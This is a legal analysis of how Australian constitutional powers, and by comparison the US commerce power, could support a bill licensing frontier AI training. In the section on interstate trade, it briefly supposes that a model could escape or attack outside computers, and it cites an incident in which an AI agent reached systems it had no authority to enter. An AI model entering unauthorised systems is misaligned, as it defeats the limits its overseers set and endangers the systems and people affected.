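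The High Court decided the case usually called *Concrete Pipes* in September 1971. All seven judges agreed that *Huddart Parker* was wrong and that Parliament could regulate a corporation's trading activities inside a state. Chief Justice Barwick warned that a law does not come within section 51(xx) merely because trading corporations are among those it binds.

The prosecution nevertheless failed. Parliament had power to regulate the three companies, but it had drafted the registration duty to cover business agreements in general, whether or not the parties were corporations. Parliament had anticipated a challenge, and section 7 of the Act set out several narrower ways the Act could apply if its general words exceeded Parliament's power, including one limited to corporations. Five of the seven judges held that to apply section 7 they would have to write a new statute, which is Parliament's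 job.

### Why "any person" is dangerous

Clause 1 of the illustrative bill has the same defect, because it binds "any person" and nothing ties it to a head of power. If the Commonwealth asked the court to read it down to constitutional corporations, the court could just as well limit it to "any person who sells models across a border" or "any person who trains a model for the defence forces". Nothing in the bill indicates which of these limits Parliament would have preferred.

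If the court refused to choose, the whole bill could fail, because every later clause applies to the person described in clause 1. Even the local trading company, the kind of company Parliament most wants to reach, would then have no duties, although Parliament could have regulated it under a law with a narrower clause 1.

Parliament replaced the 1965 Act within four months of the judgment. The new Act received assent on 20 December 1971, and Australian Competition Law's *Restrictive Trade Practices Act 1971 (Cth)* describes it as largely a re-enactment. An AI regulator could not count on similar speed. A developer would most likely bring its challenge after receiving a halt order, and if it won, it could resume training while Parliament prepared another bill.

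### What "formed" excludes

In *Huddart Parker* all five judges, including Isaacs, agreed that section 51(xx) did not allow Parliament to create corporations. Isaacs noted that where the Constitution was meant to confer such a power, it did so expressly, as in section 51(xiii), which refers to "the incorporation of banks". This part of the 1909 decision survived *Concrete Pipes*.

In 1989 the Commonwealth passed a Corporations Act that would have put the formation of most companies under national law. New South Wales, South Australia and Western Australia sued before the Act came into force. The High Court ruled for the states, six to one, in February 1990 in *New South Wales v Commonwealth*, known as the *Incorporation Case*.

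The majority treated "formed" as a past participle describing corporations that already exist. Parliament can therefore regulate new companies, but only after they are formed under another law. The majority also relied on the drafting history of the Constitution and on the agreement of the 1909 judges. Justice Deane dissented. He thought the phrase described where a corporation was formed, to distinguish Australian corporations from foreign ones, and did not exclude formation from the power.

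Deane's reading is at least as natural as the majority's, since every corporation is formed either in Australia or elsewhere, and the section needs words to separate the two groups. But the majority's reading remains the law. The Commonwealth and the states eventually solved the practical problem by agreement.

### Work Choices and the federal objection

By 2005 the Commonwealth government wanted a single system of workplace law. Earlier federal laws had relied mainly on section 51(xxxv), which covers conciliation and arbitration to prevent or settle industrial disputes extending beyond one state. The Work Choices Act instead relied mainly on the corporations power and regulated constitutional corporations as employers. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Litigation notes No. 14* records that the government expected the new system to cover up to 85 per cent of Australian employees. Five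 states and two union bodies sued, supported by the other state and both mainland territories. A record 39 barristers argued the case over six days.

In *New South Wales v Commonwealth of Australia* (2006), usually called *Work Choices*, the plaintiffs made two main arguments about section 51(xx). The first was that a corporation's foreign, trading or financial character had to matter to how the law treated it, so a rule that would suit any employer was not a law about corporations. The second was that the power covered only a corporation's dealings with outsiders, as Isaacs had held, which would have excluded its relations with its own staff. Five of the seven judges of the High Court of Australia rejected both arguments. Roth and Griffith (2006), in *The Workplace Relations Case*, a briefing for the New South Wales Parliament, report that every challenge by the states and unions failed.

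The majority adopted a passage by Justice Gaudron in *Re Pacific Coal* (2000). On the day of judgment, Club Troppo's *Blogging the Work Choices decision* (2006) identified this passage as the essence of the ruling. Gaudron said that the power extends to a corporation's "activities, functions, relationships and the business", and to the conduct of the people through whom it acts and of outsiders whose conduct could affect it.

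The corporations power covers nearly everything in the illustrative bill, provided the developer is a constitutional corporation. Training a model is an activity of the corporation even if the model is never sold, so Parliament may require a licence for it or let a regulator halt it. Parliament may also require the developer to publish a framework, report incidents and admit evaluators. It could make directors and engineers personally responsible for what the company does through them.

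The reference to outsiders means the power can also support some laws that bind "any person". In *Actors and Announcers Equity Association v Fontana Films* (1982), the High Court upheld the main part of a ban on boycotts that damaged a corporation's business. The ban applied to individuals but protected corporations. An offence of stealing model weights from a constitutional corporation could apply to anyone on the same basis.

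Justices Kirby and Callinan dissented. Their most specific objection was that section 51(xxxv) allows Parliament to deal with industrial disputes only through conciliation and arbitration, and only if the disputes cross a state border. Those limits would serve little purpose if Parliament could avoid them by addressing its law to corporations. The dissenters could also point to the referendums of 1911, 1913 and 1926, in which voters rejected proposals to widen Commonwealth power over corporations. Those proposals would have had little to add if Parliament already had most of that power. The majority answered that people vote against referendums for many reasons.

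The dissenters' broader objection concerned federalism. Corporations now do much of what governments and individuals did in 1901. Kirby foresaw that the Commonwealth could use the majority's reading to take over large parts of health care, education, town planning and even privately run prisons. He valued the division of power between governments as a protection for liberty, and Callinan thought the Act would upset the Constitution's federal balance. Griffith had predicted much the same in 1909, and he was right about how far the power would extend.

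The majority replied that the Constitution does not prescribe a particular federal balance, so judges have to work from its words. By 2006 nobody wanted to defend the old reserved powers doctrine by name. Queensland's Solicitor-General answered "Absolutely not" when Justice Kirby asked him during the hearing whether he was reviving it.

The dissenters' arguments against Work Choices apply less strongly to an AI law. The Constitution has no narrower paragraph on computing or dangerous technology, so a law based on the corporations power could not be said to evade one. The federal objection would be more persuasive against a law that controlled how state universities and hospitals used AI than against one on how large companies train frontier models.

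### When a corporation is a trading corporation

Nobody in *Work Choices* asked the High Court to define a trading corporation, and the majority left the question open. The main authority is *R v Federal Court of Australia; Ex parte WA National Football League* (1979), known as *Adamson's Case*. Brian Adamson sued under the Trade Practices Act when the Western Australian football authorities would not release him to move from a club in Perth to one in Adelaide. The league and the club argued that they existed to promote football, not to trade. The Court held by four judges to three that both were trading corporations.

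The majority looked mainly at what the bodies did, which included selling tickets and broadcasting rights, and gave less weight to why they existed. The judges disagreed on how much trading was enough. Chief Justice Barwick asked whether trading was a body's predominant and characteristic activity, while Justice Mason asked whether it was a sufficiently significant proportion of the body's overall activities. Justice Murphy required only that the trading not be insubstantial. Lower courts have generally followed a test close to Justice Mason's, which sets no fixed percentage.

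A test based on activities does not work for a corporation that has not yet done anything. In *Fencott v Muller* (1983) the High Court held, again by four to three, that a court could look at such a company's constitution to see what it was formed to do. An AI start-up with investors but no customers would probably be a trading corporation on this basis if its constitution allowed it to sell software.

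In the *Tasmanian Dam Case* (1983), a majority of the High Court held that Tasmania's Hydro-Electric Commission was a trading corporation despite its public functions. A Tasmanian statute of 1944 had established the Commission, according to later submissions by the Attorney-General for Western Australia. The Commission built dams and carried out state policy, but it also sold electricity on a large scale. Because its sales were so large, the judges did not have to decide how much trading a public body must do to qualify.

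Queensland later tried to keep a public authority outside the power by declaring in statute that it "is not a body corporate". The state created the authority, now called Queensland Rail, to employ railway workers and supply their labour to a related company. Unions wanted federal workplace law to apply and argued that the authority was still a trading corporation. The authority replied that it was not a corporation, and that it did not trade because its only customer was a related company and it made no profit.

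All seven judges of the High Court of Australia ruled for the unions in *Communications, Electrical, Electronic, Energy, Information, Postal, Plumbing and Allied Services Union* (2015), usually called *Queensland Rail*. The joint judgment by six of them noted that the authority was a separate legal entity that could own property and sue in its own name. A state parliament could not take such a body outside Commonwealth power simply by declaring that it was not a corporation. The authority also had to run its labour-hire business as a commercial enterprise, so it was a trading corporation even without a profit.

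The Court declined to give a complete definition of a corporation. It also did not need to choose between testing a body's activities and testing its purposes, because the authority was a trading corporation on either test. According to a summary on a University of Melbourne blog, the unions had argued that the trading was substantial as well as integral to the authority's operations. A body whose trading is small and incidental would be a harder case.

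### Applying the test to the six developers

Suppose Parliament amends clause 1 to cover only constitutional corporations. The **foreign company** comes within the power because it was formed outside Australia, whatever its revenue or purpose. Parliament can regulate its training abroad as well as its sales in Australia, but the bill should expressly cover the training abroad, because courts presume that a Commonwealth Act applies only to matters in Australia.

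The **local trading company** is also a straightforward case, because its income comes from subscriptions and selling a service is trade. All five substantive clauses would bind it, even for models it never releases.

The **university laboratory** is probably within the power, although it sells very little. A laboratory is normally not a separate legal entity, so the relevant corporation is the university. In *Quickenden v O'Connor* (2001) the Full Court of the Federal Court held that the University of Western Australia, which earned about 18 per cent of its revenue from trading, was a trading corporation. Isaacs had placed "scholastic" and "scientific" bodies outside the power in 1909, but he classified them by purpose. If the university is a trading corporation, *Work Choices* allows Parliament to regulate its research too. However, the High Court has never ruled on a university, and a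 small institution with few sales might fall outside the power.

The **non-profit** is probably outside the corporations power. Its charitable purpose would not exclude it, given the ruling on the football league, but giving away open weights is not trade. In *Aboriginal Legal Service of Western Australia v Lawrence (No 2)* (2008), the state's Court of Appeal held that a government-funded body providing free legal help was not a trading corporation. That could change for the non-profit as it grew. If it received $150 million a year in donations and started selling hosted access to its model, sales of $5 million would be about 3 per cent of its income, which might not be enough to make it a trading corporation, but sales of $40 million would be about 21 per cent, more than the share in *Quickenden*.

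If the same non-profit had incorporated in California, it would be a foreign corporation and the bill would bind it regardless of its sales. Parliament can therefore regulate an American charity more easily than an Australian one doing identical work. This result comes from the text of section 51(xx), and a drafter cannot change it by redefining "trading".

The **unincorporated partnership** is outside the power because an ordinary Australian partnership is not a legal entity separate from its partners, and these partners are individuals. State law allows some limited partnerships to incorporate, which gives them separate legal personality. After *Queensland Rail*, a court would probably treat an incorporated limited partnership as a corporation.

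The **state government agency** is outside the power on the assumed facts, because it sells nothing. If it is a government department, it is also part of the state, which is a body politic and not a corporation. But the state could change the result by reorganising the agency. A separate authority that charged state hospitals for access to the model would resemble Queensland Rail, even if it only recovered its costs.

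A state might try to avoid this by calling the authority a body politic. Bartier Perry's *Are you in or are you out* explains that New South Wales has done so with its local councils, but the law firm doubts that such a declaration is conclusive after *Queensland Rail*. The High Court left some room for argument, because the Queensland statute provided that the authority did not represent the state, and only Victoria argued that it was part of the state. An agency whose statute made it the state's representative would have a stronger argument that it falls outside section 51(xx).

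### Redrafting clause 1

The Fair Work Act 2009, which now governs most Australian employment, defines a constitutional corporation as "a corporation to which paragraph 51(xx) of the Constitution applies". A drafter can use the same definition:

> **1. Application.**
> (a) This Act applies to a constitutional corporation that trains an AI model with more than 10^26 operations in Australia.
> (b) It also applies to a constitutional corporation that trains such a model elsewhere and supplies the model, or access to it, in Australia.
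> (c) A corporation trains a model if it does the training itself or has another person do it on the corporation's behalf.
> (d) "Constitutional corporation" means a corporation to which paragraph 51(xx) of the Constitution applies.

Clauses 2 to 6 would then refer to "the corporation" instead of "the person". Paragraph (c) stops a company from avoiding the Act by paying a partnership to train its model. For models trained abroad, clause 2 should require a licence before supply rather than before training, because a foreign company may finish training long before it decides to sell in Australia.

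The new clause binds the foreign company, the local trading company and probably the university. The bill no longer covers the partnership, the state agency or, in all likelihood, the non-profit. Those are half of the test developers, but the bill now has a much firmer constitutional basis for regulating the companies at the frontier today.

The definition follows the limit of the power exactly, so a court would not need to read it down, but a developer near that limit, such as a university or charity, cannot tell from the Act whether it has to comply. It would have to compare its income with the facts of decided cases, and the answer could change from year to year. A drafter could reduce the uncertainty by letting the regulator publish a list of the corporations it considers bound. The list would be only guidance, because a court would still decide whether each body was within section 51(xx).

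### Regulating a company and prescribing its form

As well as regulating what AI companies do, some legislators may want developers to adopt a particular legal form, such as the American public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI both use that form. Whether section 51(xx) allows Parliament to pursue this aim depends on how it does so.

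Parliament could not use section 51(xx) to create a new type of "frontier AI corporation" and let people register one. Under the *Incorporation Case*, the power does not extend to forming corporations, whatever the reason for creating them. Parliament also could not rely on section 51(xx) alone to order the partnership to incorporate. The order would bind individuals because they were not a corporation, whereas the section covers laws about corporations.

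Once a constitutional corporation exists, Parliament could probably require it to appoint a board safety committee, hold a minimum amount of capital or publish audited accounts before it trains a frontier model. These rules affect internal management, which Isaacs would have left to the states, but the *Work Choices* majority refused to limit the power to a corporation's external dealings. Even Higgins, who read the power narrowly, thought Parliament could set capital and audit requirements as conditions of doing business.

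A licence condition could come close to the line between regulating a company and forming one if it required a developer to move its AI work into a new subsidiary whose constitution the Act prescribes word for word. The Commonwealth would argue that it was regulating the existing parent company. A challenger would reply that Parliament was dictating how to form the subsidiary, and no High Court decision settles the question. A drafter can avoid the dispute by requiring the existing company to separate its AI accounts and staff, and letting it decide whether to form a subsidiary under ordinary company law.

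## Covering the developers that Australia's corporations power misses

Because clause 1 is limited to constitutional corporations, the illustrative bill does not cover the partnership or the state agency, and probably does not cover the non-profit. There is some doubt about whether it covers the university. Parliament has other powers that depend on what a developer does or where it does it, rather than on its legal form.

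None of those powers mentions computing, but aviation offers a precedent. Kuribayashi notes in a thesis on Australian air law that the Constitution contains no specific power over aviation, so the trade and commerce power became an important source of control. The High Court has ruled on how several of these powers apply to pilots and airlines, and its decisions are a fair guide to how it might treat AI.

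### Interstate and overseas trade

Section 51(i) covers "trade and commerce with other countries, and among the States". If the partnership is in Sydney and sells model access to customers in Melbourne or Singapore, Parliament can regulate those sales. Sales to customers in Sydney are local trade, which the section does not mention.

The Commonwealth Parliament can sometimes regulate trade within a state to protect interstate trade. In 1964 New South Wales wanted more competition among airlines, so its transport commissioner cancelled one airline's licence to fly between Sydney and Dubbo and gave the route to a rival. Commonwealth regulations required a separate licence, which depended on the safety, regularity and efficiency of air navigation. The Commonwealth had licensed the first airline and was unwilling to license the second. Each airline therefore had only one of the two licences it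 needed, and the first airline sued.

Five of the seven judges held that section 51(i) supported the Commonwealth licence even for flights within one state, according to *Airlines of New South Wales Pty Limited v. New South Wales*, a 1965 case note in the Federal Law Review. In 1936 the Court had rejected similar rules for local flights. The power had not changed by 1965, but air traffic was heavier and aircraft were faster, and interstate flights could be safe only if local flights followed the same rules.

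The Commonwealth lost on regulation 200B, which would have entitled its licence holders to fly regardless of state law. MDWiki's *Airlines of New South Wales Pty Ltd v New South Wales* explains Chief Justice Barwick's reasoning that a rule authorising flights went further than a rule making them safe. New South Wales therefore kept its own licensing system, although Papers Past's *Air Licensing Right Upheld*, a press report from the day of judgment, reports that Barwick dissented on that result. An AI licence based on section 51(i) would have the same weakness. It could stop an unsafe training run but could not entitle a developer to build a data centre that a state had refused to approve.

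For a model kept within one state, the Commonwealth would have to argue that the model might escape or attack computers elsewhere and so endanger interstate trade. The Medicare incident supports this argument because it shows that an AI agent can reach systems it has no authority to enter. But local flights can endanger interstate ones because aircraft share the same airspace every day, and a court would want evidence that local training creates a comparable danger. An economic argument would be weaker. In a 1976 case about the national airline, most of the judges held that making interstate services more profitable was not enough to bring local flights within section 51(i).

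The section is of little use for regulating the non-profit, since giving away model weights is probably not trade. But Parliament could use it to regulate developers through their equipment. Parliament can ban imports or allow them on conditions, so it could require anyone importing AI chips in bulk to agree not to use them for a large training run without a licence.

### Communications services

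Section 51(v) covers "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services". In 1934 inspectors found a radio in Dulcie Williams' Sydney home. She had no listener's licence, and a magistrate fined her £1. She argued that Parliament had no power over broadcasting, because a radio audience can only listen and nothing it hears is private.

The High Court of Australia upheld her conviction in *The King against Brislan; Ex parte Williams* (1935), with Justice Dixon dissenting. Chief Justice Latham said that post, telegraph and telephone are all communication services, that broadcasting is one too, and that forms of communication not yet invented might also be. He also said Parliament could set conditions on such services or prohibit them altogether. In *Jones v Commonwealth (No 2)* (1965), the Court applied the power to television and allowed the Commonwealth to acquire land for a broadcaster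 that made programmes as well as transmitting them.

Latham also explained that the power does not cover everything that uses electricity, as broadcasting does, because power lines are not a communications service. Similarly, the post office's use of horses did not give Parliament a power over horses. G. J. Davies, writing in the Federal Law Review in 1965, worried that the Court had not defined the service carefully enough. On a loose reading, he wrote, the Commonwealth could set up a company to print novels, send them to subscribers by post and call this a postal service.

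Suppose the partnership buys its own chips, puts them in a warehouse in Melbourne and trains a model there without connecting it to an outside network. The chips exchange a lot of data, but only to do arithmetic. The training is not a communications service because nobody is using the warehouse to communicate with anybody else, and plans to put the model online later would not change that.

The assumed facts are more helpful to the Commonwealth because the partnership rents its chips. It probably sends its data and instructions to the data centre over the internet, and so uses a carriage service, the term in Australian statutes for a service that carries communications by cable or radio. Parliament could require a licence for using a carriage service to run a training job above the threshold. A challenger would argue that the network is only incidental to training. The Commonwealth has the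 better argument, since the rule would apply to the use of the network itself, but no High Court decision settles the point.

Supply over the internet is much easier to regulate. The network that connects a chatbot to its users is certainly a communications service, though it may be debatable whether the chatbot itself is one. Commonwealth law already punishes people who use a carriage service to menace or harass others. Parliament could likewise forbid anyone to use a carriage service to supply a frontier model that independent evaluators have not examined. The ban would cover the non-profit when it posts its weights for download, even though it charges nothing.

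### External affairs

Section 51(xxix) lets Parliament legislate on "external affairs", which includes carrying out Australia's treaties. A majority held in the *Tasmanian Dam Case* that the treaty can deal with a subject Parliament could not otherwise regulate, such as world heritage. But the law has to carry out the treaty.

Parliament's first air navigation rules failed for that reason. In *The King against Burgess; Ex parte Henry* (1936), the Commonwealth defended them as carrying out an international air convention. Two of the High Court judges who found them invalid said that their real purpose was to control civil aviation throughout Australia. In the 1965 case, the airline argued that the Commonwealth regulations were supported by the Chicago Convention of 1944, which requires countries to seek uniform safety standards. No judge thought that the convention supported regulation 200B,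 because it did not oblige Australia to authorise airlines to fly. The Court now asks whether a law is reasonably capable of being considered appropriate and adapted to implementing the treaty.

A treaty could support the whole illustrative bill only if it committed Australia to licensing large training runs, requiring incident reports, arranging independent evaluation and halting dangerous models, and applied to developers of every legal form. A declaration that governments will cooperate on AI safety would be too vague. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which non-European countries can join, would partly support the bill. It requires countries to manage risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, so it would be a weak basis for licensing the training of an unreleased model.

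Aviation shows how much national regulation a suitable treaty could support. Under the Civil Aviation Act 1988, as the Federal Court of Australia described it in *Heli-Aust Pty Limited v Cahill* (2011), a national authority sets safety standards, issues licences and monitors the industry. The authority must act consistently with the Chicago Convention, and the Act binds the state governments. An AI treaty with similarly definite obligations could bring all six test developers under one regulator.

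The external affairs power also covers places, people and events physically outside Australia, with or without a treaty. In *Polyukhovich v Commonwealth* (1991) the High Court upheld a law on war crimes committed in Europe during the Second World War. Parliament could therefore regulate a Sydney partnership that trains its model on chips in Malaysia.

### Defence, the territories and aliens

Section 51(vi) gives Parliament power over naval and military defence. Courts read this power more broadly in wartime than in peacetime, but the enemy need not be a foreign state. In *Thomas v Mowbray* (2007) the High Court upheld a system of orders restricting the movements of people connected with terrorism. The power could probably support rules to protect model weights from foreign spies, or to stop a developer from releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons. Licensing every large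 model, including one that reads hospital scans, would be harder to justify. Under the *Communist Party Case*, Parliament cannot bring such models within the power simply by declaring them dangerous.

In the *Tasmanian Dam Case*, four judges rejected the Commonwealth's argument that its Act rested on an inherent power belonging to a national government, according to *Chapter 5* by the journalist Crispin Hull. A drafter therefore may not be able to rely on a general national power, even for a danger as serious as this.

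Section 122 is much broader, but only within the territories and where a law is sufficiently connected with one. It lets Parliament make laws for the government of any territory, so Parliament can regulate anyone who trains a model in Canberra or Darwin. The power can extend into a state if the law has a sufficient connection with a territory. In the 1976 airline case, three of the five judges relied on it to let the national airline carry passengers between Perth and Port Hedland, both in Western Australia, as part of its service to Darwin. The power does not cover a partnership that trains in Sydney and has no dealings with a territory.

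Section 51(xix) also gives Parliament power over aliens. In a partnership of four Australians and one American, Parliament could place duties on the American because of her citizenship alone. She could avoid them by leaving the partnership.

### Writing several powers into one Act

Listing narrower readings did not save the 1965 trade practices law from being invalid, so Parliament now starts with a rule within its constitutional power and then extends it step by step.

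Section 6 of the *Competition and Consumer Act 2010* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025 compilation) is the standard example. Many provisions of the Act apply to a "corporation". Section 6 also makes most of the Act apply as if "trade or commerce" meant only overseas, interstate or territory trade, or supply to the Commonwealth, and as if "corporation" included a person who is not one. Other subsections extend particular provisions in a similar way, but with different limits. One covers consumer law breaches that involve post, telegraph, telephone, radio or television, and another covers conduct in a territory.

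Suppose a sole trader in Melbourne misleads a customer. He is not a corporation, so the ordinary version of the Act does not apply to him. If the customer is in Perth, he breaks the version for interstate trade. If she lives next door but he misleads her by telephone, he breaks the version for telephone services. If he misleads her in person, the Commonwealth has to leave the matter to state law.

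Each version is complete, so a court does not have to invent a limit, and if one version is invalid the others can stand. The High Court accepted the technique in *R v Australian Industrial Court; Ex parte CLM Holdings* (1977). The main drawback is that the Act is hard to read. Section 6 takes up about nine pages, and the sole trader would probably need a lawyer to work out which version he had breached.

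The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which protects assets such as ports, hospitals and data centres, uses a simpler list. As enacted, section 13 covered constitutional corporations, aliens, and anyone reporting on or operating an asset linked to a territory, interstate or overseas trade, or defence (Cyber Policy Portal). By June 2026 those three links had grown to eight, and the additions included use in banking, insurance, broadcasting and carriage services (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026). The drafter may need to add to the list as Parliament widens an Act's scope.

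The critical infrastructure Act also covers partnerships, trusts and unincorporated foreign companies, with some modifications (Cyber Policy Portal, 2018). An AI law would need modifications too, because it would have to place a partnership's duties on the partners.

### A clause for the other developers

The bill could keep the redrafted clause 1 for corporations and add this clause after it:

> **1A. Other developers.**
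> (a) This Act also applies to any other person who trains an AI model with more than 10^26 operations, so far as the person:
> (i) trains the model in a Territory;
> (ii) trains the model outside Australia and supplies it in Australia;
> (iii) uses a carriage service to carry out the training or to supply the model;
> (iv) supplies the model in trade or commerce with other countries, among the States, or between a State and a Territory; or
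> (v) trains the model for the defence of Australia.
> (b) Each item in paragraph (a) operates separately. If one exceeds Parliament's power, the others still apply.
> (c) If the developer is a partnership, each partner owes the developer's duties, and any partner may perform them for all.
> (d) This Act binds the State governments, but nobody may prosecute a State government under it.
> (e) Nobody may use a power under this Act to impair a State's capacity to function as a government.

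The words "so far as" limit what the regulator can do. If the partnership trains its model in the closed Melbourne warehouse and then sells access online, items (iii) and (iv) apply to the supply but not to the training. The regulator could require evaluation before release and halt the sales, but it could not require a licence before training or stop a training run. For supply, clause 2 should therefore require a licence before the model goes on sale, as it already does for foreign companies.

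The drafter should define "supply" to include giving a model away. The Competition and Consumer Act's definition of supplying goods mentions sale, exchange, lease and hire, but not gifts. If a court treated downloaded weights as goods, a bill that copied this definition might not cover the non-profit.

Parliament can also regulate some of these developers indirectly, through the companies that serve them. Businesses that rent out chips are usually constitutional corporations, so another clause could forbid them from supplying an unlicensed customer with enough computing power for a frontier training run. The partnership could avoid that clause only by buying its own chips. The Commonwealth would need help from the states, perhaps through a referral of power, to regulate a closed warehouse directly.

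### When the developer is a state government

The state agency sells nothing, so the trade and commerce power in section 51(i) adds little. If the state's hospitals use its model over a network, the communications power in section 51(v) can support duties on that use. Those duties would still be subject to the constitutional limit that protects the states as governments.

The Banking Act 1945 barred private banks from doing business with a state or its authorities, including local councils, without the Commonwealth Treasurer's consent. The City of Melbourne wanted to keep its bank and challenged the provision. In *Melbourne Corporation v Commonwealth* (1947), the High Court struck it down by five judges to one, even though Parliament has an express power over banking. The Constitution is premised on the states continuing as separate governments, so the Commonwealth may not single them out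 for special burdens or seriously impair their capacity to govern.

The Commonwealth can still regulate state governments in many ordinary ways. In *Re Australian Education Union* (1995) the Court held that national industrial awards could set minimum wages for most state employees. The awards could not set the number of people a state employed, or the terms on which it employed ministers, judges and senior officials.

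On that reasoning, a state agency would probably have to report incidents and admit evaluators, because these duties apply to every developer and leave the state free to run its hospitals. A halt order would be more controversial. It would probably stand if it stopped an experimental training run, but it might seriously impair the state's ability to provide health care if it shut down a model that every emergency department relied on. Paragraph (e) follows a similar provision in the critical infrastructure Act and would let a court set aside one damaging order without striking down the regulator's power to make others.

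The banking case also shows a risk for the clause on rented chips. A rule that prevented chip companies from serving state governments without Commonwealth consent would closely resemble the rule in the Banking Act, so the clause should apply to every customer on the same terms.

*Melbourne Corporation* gives a university less protection. A state statute may have created the university, but teaching and research are not normally part of governing the state, so a general AI law is unlikely to affect the state's capacity to govern.

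### Why a contract does not avoid the problem

The Commonwealth might try to avoid these limits by paying the partnership or the non-profit to accept safety conditions. Two cases brought by Ronald Williams make this harder. Williams, whose children attended a state school in Toowoomba, Queensland, objected to Commonwealth payments for a chaplain there. The Commonwealth had a contract with the organisation that supplied the chaplain, but no Act specifically authorised the programme.

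In *Williams v Commonwealth* (2012) the High Court held, by six judges to one, that the government could not make the contract or the payments without authority from Parliament. About a week later Parliament passed a law authorising hundreds of spending programmes. Williams sued again, and in *Williams v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2014) the Court held unanimously that this law did not validly support the chaplaincy payments because they did not fall under any head of power.

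An agreement with an AI laboratory could run into either problem. The government needs an Act to pay a trading company to let officials test its models, and the corporations power can support one. Parliament may have no power to authorise paying the partnership to accept a halt order on work in its closed warehouse, just as it has no power to impose the order. The Court accepted that the government can make contracts for its ordinary functions, so a department can buy AI software for its own staff without a special Act. A non-binding agreement to share safety information, with no payment on either side, is also unlikely to raise either problem, but the regulator could not enforce it.

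Another route is section 96, which lets Parliament grant money to a state on conditions. The Commonwealth could use it to fund a university or hospital system that follows the national AI rules. The state would have to accept the money, and the grant would not bind a partnership that wanted nothing from either government.

### Coverage of the six developers

The ratings below assume that the bill includes clause 1A, that domestic developers train their models in a state, and that Australia has not joined a suitable treaty. "High" means High Court decisions clearly support the duty. "Moderate" means the Commonwealth has the better argument but there is no decision on the point, and "low" means the duty would probably fail.

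| Developer | Power | Confidence: duties on training | Confidence: duties on supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign company | Corporations | High | High |
| Local trading company | Corporations | High | High |
| University laboratory | Corporations, with communications as a second basis | Moderate to high | High if it supplies online |
| Non-profit | Communications | Moderate if it trains over a carriage service; low in a closed facility | High for online release |
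| Unincorporated partnership | Communications; trade if it sells across a border | Moderate on rented chips; low in a closed facility | High online or across a border |
| State government agency | Communications, subject to *Melbourne Corporation* | Low to moderate | Moderate for reports and evaluation; low for halting a model that hospitals rely on |

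## Testing the bill against the United States commerce power

The US Constitution gives Congress no general power over corporations. American companies form under state law, and Congress regulates them mainly through its power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations, and among the several States". A developer's legal form therefore matters much less than in Australia. Congress can regulate a partnership as easily as a company if the partnership's activities are closely enough connected with trade across a state or national border.

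The Supreme Court has changed its view of that connection several times. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), which set out the present test, Chief Justice Rehnquist traced many of the changes.

### The narrow reading, 1869 to 1936

Samuel Paul sold fire insurance in Virginia for New York companies without the required state licence, and a court fined him $50. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that an insurance policy was a local contract and not a transaction of commerce, even when the insurer and the customer lived in different states. The case concerned Virginia's power, but Congress left insurance to the states for the next 75 years. On the same reasoning, a chatbot subscription might be a local contract and not commerce.

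Congress began to regulate business nationally with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 and the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. In *United States v. E. C. Knight Co.* (1895), a sugar company had bought its rivals until it controlled about 98 per cent of the country's refining capacity. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not reach this monopoly, because manufacturing comes before commerce and is not part of it. Training is the manufacturing stage of an AI model, so the licence in clause 2 of the illustrative bill would have failed under this rule.

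Congress then tried to regulate factories by controlling what crossed state lines. A 1916 Act banned the interstate shipment of goods from factories that employed children under 14. Roland Dagenhart, whose sons worked in a North Carolina cotton mill, challenged the Act, and in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918) the Court struck it down by five to four. The majority thought that the goods were harmless and that Congress was really regulating conditions inside the factory. A ban on selling unlicensed models across state lines would have met the same objection.

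By the 1930s the Court was asking whether an activity affected interstate commerce directly or only indirectly. In *Schechter Poultry* (1935), it held that the wages and hours of workers at a Brooklyn chicken slaughterhouse had only an indirect effect. Most of the chickens came from other states, but the buyers were local. *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) reached the same result for miners, although much of their coal left the state. The size of the effect made no difference, so training an AI model in Texas would have been a local matter even if the model had a hundred million users in other states.

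In both decisions, the Court also objected to Congress letting private industry groups make binding rules. That objection is separate from the commerce power, but it could arise if the evaluators in clause 5 were private bodies that both wrote and applied the safety standards.

### The expansion of 1937 to 1944

The steel company Jones & Laughlin fired ten union workers at its plant in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and argued that a manufacturer's labour relations were beyond Congress's power. In *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp.* (1937) the Court disagreed, five to four. It now asked whether a local activity had a "close and substantial relation" to interstate commerce, rather than whether its effect was direct. A strike at a company with mines, ships and railways in several states clearly had such a relation. Four years later, in *United States v. Darby*, the Court upheld national rules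 on wages and hours and overruled *Hammer*.

*Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) took the commerce power furthest. A federal quota meant to keep prices up limited Roscoe Filburn to 11.1 acres of wheat on his Ohio farm. He sowed 23 acres, intending to use the excess on the farm, and challenged the resulting penalty of about $117. The Court unanimously ruled against him, reasoning that growing wheat for his own use reduced the amount he needed to buy. His own effect on the market was trivial, but many farmers doing the same could affect the national price.

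In *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944) the Court removed the obstacle that *Paul* had created. Prosecutors had accused nearly 200 fire insurance companies of fixing prices across six southern states. By four votes to three, the Court held that an insurance business conducted across state lines is interstate commerce. Congress chose to return most insurance regulation to the states the next year. A chatbot subscription, which involves a constant exchange of questions and answers across state lines, is at least as clearly commerce.

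### The limits since 1995

*Lopez* was the first case in over fifty years in which the Court struck down a significant federal law under the Commerce Clause, according to Teaching American History's *US v. Lopez* (1995). A student had brought a handgun to his San Antonio high school, and federal prosecutors charged him under an Act that banned guns near schools. The Court held the Act invalid by five votes to four. It said that Congress may regulate three categories of activity:

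- **Channels of interstate commerce:** the routes that trade uses, such as highways and telephone lines. Congress may keep them free from harmful uses.
- **Instrumentalities, people and things in interstate commerce:** aircraft and goods in transit, for example. Congress may protect them even from a threat that arises within one state.
- **Activities that substantially affect interstate commerce:** these include local activities, such as Filburn's wheat growing.

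The government relied on the third category. It argued that guns near schools lead to violent crime, which raises insurance costs and deters travel, and that frightened pupils learn less and become less productive workers. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that, on this reasoning, Congress could regulate marriage or set a national school curriculum. Possessing a gun near a school was not economic activity. The Act also lacked a jurisdictional element, a requirement that prosecutors prove a connection with interstate commerce in each case.

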